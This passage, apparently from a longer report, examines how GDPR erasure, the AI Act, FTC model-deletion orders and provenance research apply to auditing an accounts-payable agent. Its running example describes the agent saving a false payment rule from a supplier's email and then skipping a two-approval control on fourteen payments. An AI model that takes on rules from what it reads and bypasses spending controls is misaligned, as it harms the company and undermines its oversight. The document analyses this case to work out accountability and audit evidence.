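The AI Act does not affect the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have data about them erased in certain cases, such as when an organisation no longer needs it or has processed it unlawfully. Note N1 may name the supplier's employee who sent the email, even though the rule in it is not about a person. The recruitment agent's notes are likely to contain much more personal data.

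The GDPR lets an organisation keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation or to make or defend a legal claim. The AI Act's six-month rule for keeping logs appears to be such an obligation, but it applies only where other law, particularly data protection law, does not provide otherwise. Since each law makes an exception for the other, the most sensible reading is that a provider should keep its logs but leave out personal data that nobody needs for tracing.

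The exception for legal claims is more useful in the payment case. The supplier whose money went to the wrong firm may sue, so the company can keep the evidence for that dispute. The GDPR also allows "restriction", which means an organisation can store data but mostly can't use it, for example while someone disputes its accuracy. This is close to quarantine, as long as the harness keeps the restricted note out of the agent's context.

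Operators have three common ways to reconcile erasure with evidence, and each solves only part of the problem.

Pseudonymised logs replace a name with a code and store the key elsewhere, so an investigator can still follow one person's data through the agent. But while the company holds the key, the data remains personal and the right to erasure applies. Even if the company destroys the key, the data may still be personal, because a phrase such as "the finance director of this supplier" can identify someone without a name.

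An auditor can use a hash to check whether a copy of a note is genuine. But if the company destroys the secret value that protects the hash from guessing, as suggested earlier, the auditor can no longer check surviving copies this way.

A deletion record that leaves out the deleted content, like the signed forgetting event described earlier, helps the company show that it complied. But nobody can use it to find out whether the item changed a payment, because a replay needs the text.

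A better solution for N1 is to remove the person and keep the rule. Suppose the note reads, "Maria Lopez at Northfield says invoices under $5,000 need one approval." The company can replace "Maria Lopez at Northfield" with "A supplier's employee". Before it erases the original, it should rerun a payment with each version. If the agent behaves the same way, the edited note is adequate evidence of the rule's effect. An organisation normally has a month to answer an erasure request, which is enough time for fourteen payments.

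This does not work when the personal fact caused the decision. If the recruitment agent marked an applicant down because of a note about an illness, deleting the mention of the illness would also delete the evidence of why it did so. The employer would have to rely on the exception for legal claims, restrict the note to the people handling the dispute, and erase it once the risk of a claim has passed.

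The right to erasure can also apply to model weights. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It also accepted that a regulator could order a company to delete a model it had developed unlawfully. Because approximate unlearning can hide information without removing it, unloading or retraining an adapter is a much stronger response to such an order.

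### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. According to the FTC, the company had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts and misled users about its face recognition. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, the facial data it had collected without consent, and any models or algorithms developed with users' photos or facial data.

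Later orders followed the same pattern. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission, along with any algorithms derived from it. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete images from its face recognition system and the algorithms built with them, and tell other firms that had received the images to do the same.

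These orders are useful precedents because they required companies to delete both the source data and what they had made from it. Withdrawing N1 likewise means dealing with S1, K1 and A1. The orders also show the value of provenance records, since a company that can't show which models used the data may find it hard to prove that any of its models are unaffected.

The orders are weaker precedents for selective withdrawal. Each binds a single company and responded to alleged wrongdoing in how that company collected or used people's data, not to a false lesson. They also removed whole models, so nobody had to work out what one record had contributed. If a regulator applied the same remedy to the accounts-payable agent, the company would probably have to delete A1 and everything useful that A1 had learned.

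### Does a complete record establish responsibility?

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, published in May 2026, argues that nobody can assign responsibility for an agent's actions without three things: a measure of what each party contributed, a record that traces the contribution, and a way to interrupt the agent before the harm is done. Its main reason is that harm can come from a combination of parts that each passed its own inspection. It defines the contribution of a party p to a harm ω in a run τ as

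κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

that is, the probability of the harm as things happened, minus its probability without that party's relevant decisions. Suppose reruns send a payment to the wrong firm 90% of the time, but only 20% of the time without the supplier's email. The supplier's contribution is then 0.7. If the company had reviewed new skills, the figure would also have been 20%, so the company's contribution is 0.7 as well.

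The paper then makes responsibility proportional to this number, but only for harms the party could reasonably have foreseen. The supplier had no reason to think its email would change another company's payment policy, so its responsibility is zero. The company could have foreseen the danger of letting an agent write its own payment rules. This sensible result depends on evidence about what each party knew as well as on a causal test.

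Like a replay that removes one item at a time, the formula misses causes that duplicate each other. If two vendors had each supplied a skill containing the false rule, and both should have known better, each vendor's contribution would be zero and neither would be responsible under the formula. The formula also doesn't determine the size of each party's share. Institutions such as regulators bear any responsibility that no party bears, but the definition does not fix how much a contribution of 0.7 counts for, so the company could bear half of the responsibility or all of it.

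Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, identifies a different gap. A perfect record from N1 to K1 would show where K1 came from but not whether anyone had good grounds to use it. Azarang calls a release justifiable if the evidence available at the time supported it, and proposes four conditions, which can be applied to K1:

- The K1 that the company tested is exactly the K1 that it put into use.
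- The rest of the agent, such as its model, instructions and tools, is also the same as in the test.
- The test results come from that version and not from an earlier one.
- Someone with the right authority approved that version, after the evidence was available.

K1 fails the last condition because nobody approved it. A program could detect the missing approval and block the release, but a record of K1's origins alone would not prevent the release. The two papers are compatible, since the first argues that provenance is necessary and the second that it is not sufficient.

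Azarang's conditions require an approval but not careful review, so a manager could satisfy them by approving K1 without reading it. The list of parts that must match also omits the contents of memory, so an agent could pass every check and later save N1.

### What existing platforms record

To find out whether ordinary records could support such checks, Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms. Twenty build and release ordinary software, and 27 host AI models or agents. The table shows how many record each item by default:

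| Item | Software release platforms (20) | AI platforms (27) |
|---|---|---|
| A hash of the released file or model | 5 | 7 |
| Who approved the release, and when | 13 | 8 |
| What the release was made from | 0 | 11 |
| A hash covering the agent's whole configuration | 0 | 0 |
| A fixed version number for all or most of the configuration | Not reported | 16 |

A version number identifies an agent less reliably than a hash because the agent can change while the number stays the same. On Vercel, for instance, a released version cannot be edited, but a separate team setting can change which model answers its requests. An auditor who saw the same version number on two dates could not be sure that the same agent was running.

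Azarang also examined 30 public software projects to see whether their published evidence matched the checks they had set up. Fifteen used tools that produce signed statements linking a released file to the process that built it. An outsider could verify that link from start to finish for five of the fifteen. Another two had published files, but Azarang found no signed statements for them. Azarang could not judge the other eight, in seven cases because the project published only source code on the site Azarang checked and its finished files elsewhere.

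These results are evidence about record-keeping habits, not about agents, because none of the 30 pipelines treated an agent's whole configuration as the thing being released. The survey relies on vendors' claims in their documentation. Azarang did the grading twice, using Claude models. In the study of projects, the two rounds agreed on the quality of the published evidence in only 19 of 30 cases, although both identified the same five successes. The absence of a full-configuration hash is the firmest finding, since one counterexample would disprove it and the second round of grading found none.

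### What an auditor could ask for about N1

An auditor can ask for anything, but the company has to have it only if some duty required the company to create or keep it:

| Evidence | Duty for the accounts-payable agent today | Duty if the agent were high-risk, from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's email | Possibly accounting or tax law | The same |
| The text of N1 and its earlier versions | None, though a person named in N1 can ask for the data about them | Logging, but the provider chooses the detail |
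| The links from N1 to S1, K1 and A1 | None | None; the documentation describes the system only in general |
| A log showing which item was in use for each payment | None | Possibly logging, with no required fields |
| Tests and approval of K1 | None in the AI Act | A new assessment, if K1 is a substantial modification |
| A replay without the false rule | None | None; after a serious incident the provider must investigate, but by any method |
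| Proof that the rule has gone | None, except for personal data under the GDPR | Corrective action after a serious incident, with no set form of proof |

An ordinary financial audit may achieve more than the AI Act in the case of N1. The two-approval rule is a spending control, which auditors routinely test. Azarang notes that auditing standards treat a verbal assurance as weak evidence, to be combined with inspecting records or repeating the procedure. An auditor could select the fourteen payments, ask for both approvals on each, and have the company process a test invoice for $3,200. That would expose the breach even if the auditor didn't know how the agent's memory works, but finding N1 would still depend on records the company had chosen to keep.

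Customers and insurers can go further by requiring the missing records in their contracts. The most valuable terms would cover the links between artifacts and the log of what was in use for each decision. These matter most because no current duty clearly requires either record, and the company may be unable to recreate them once a dispute has begun.
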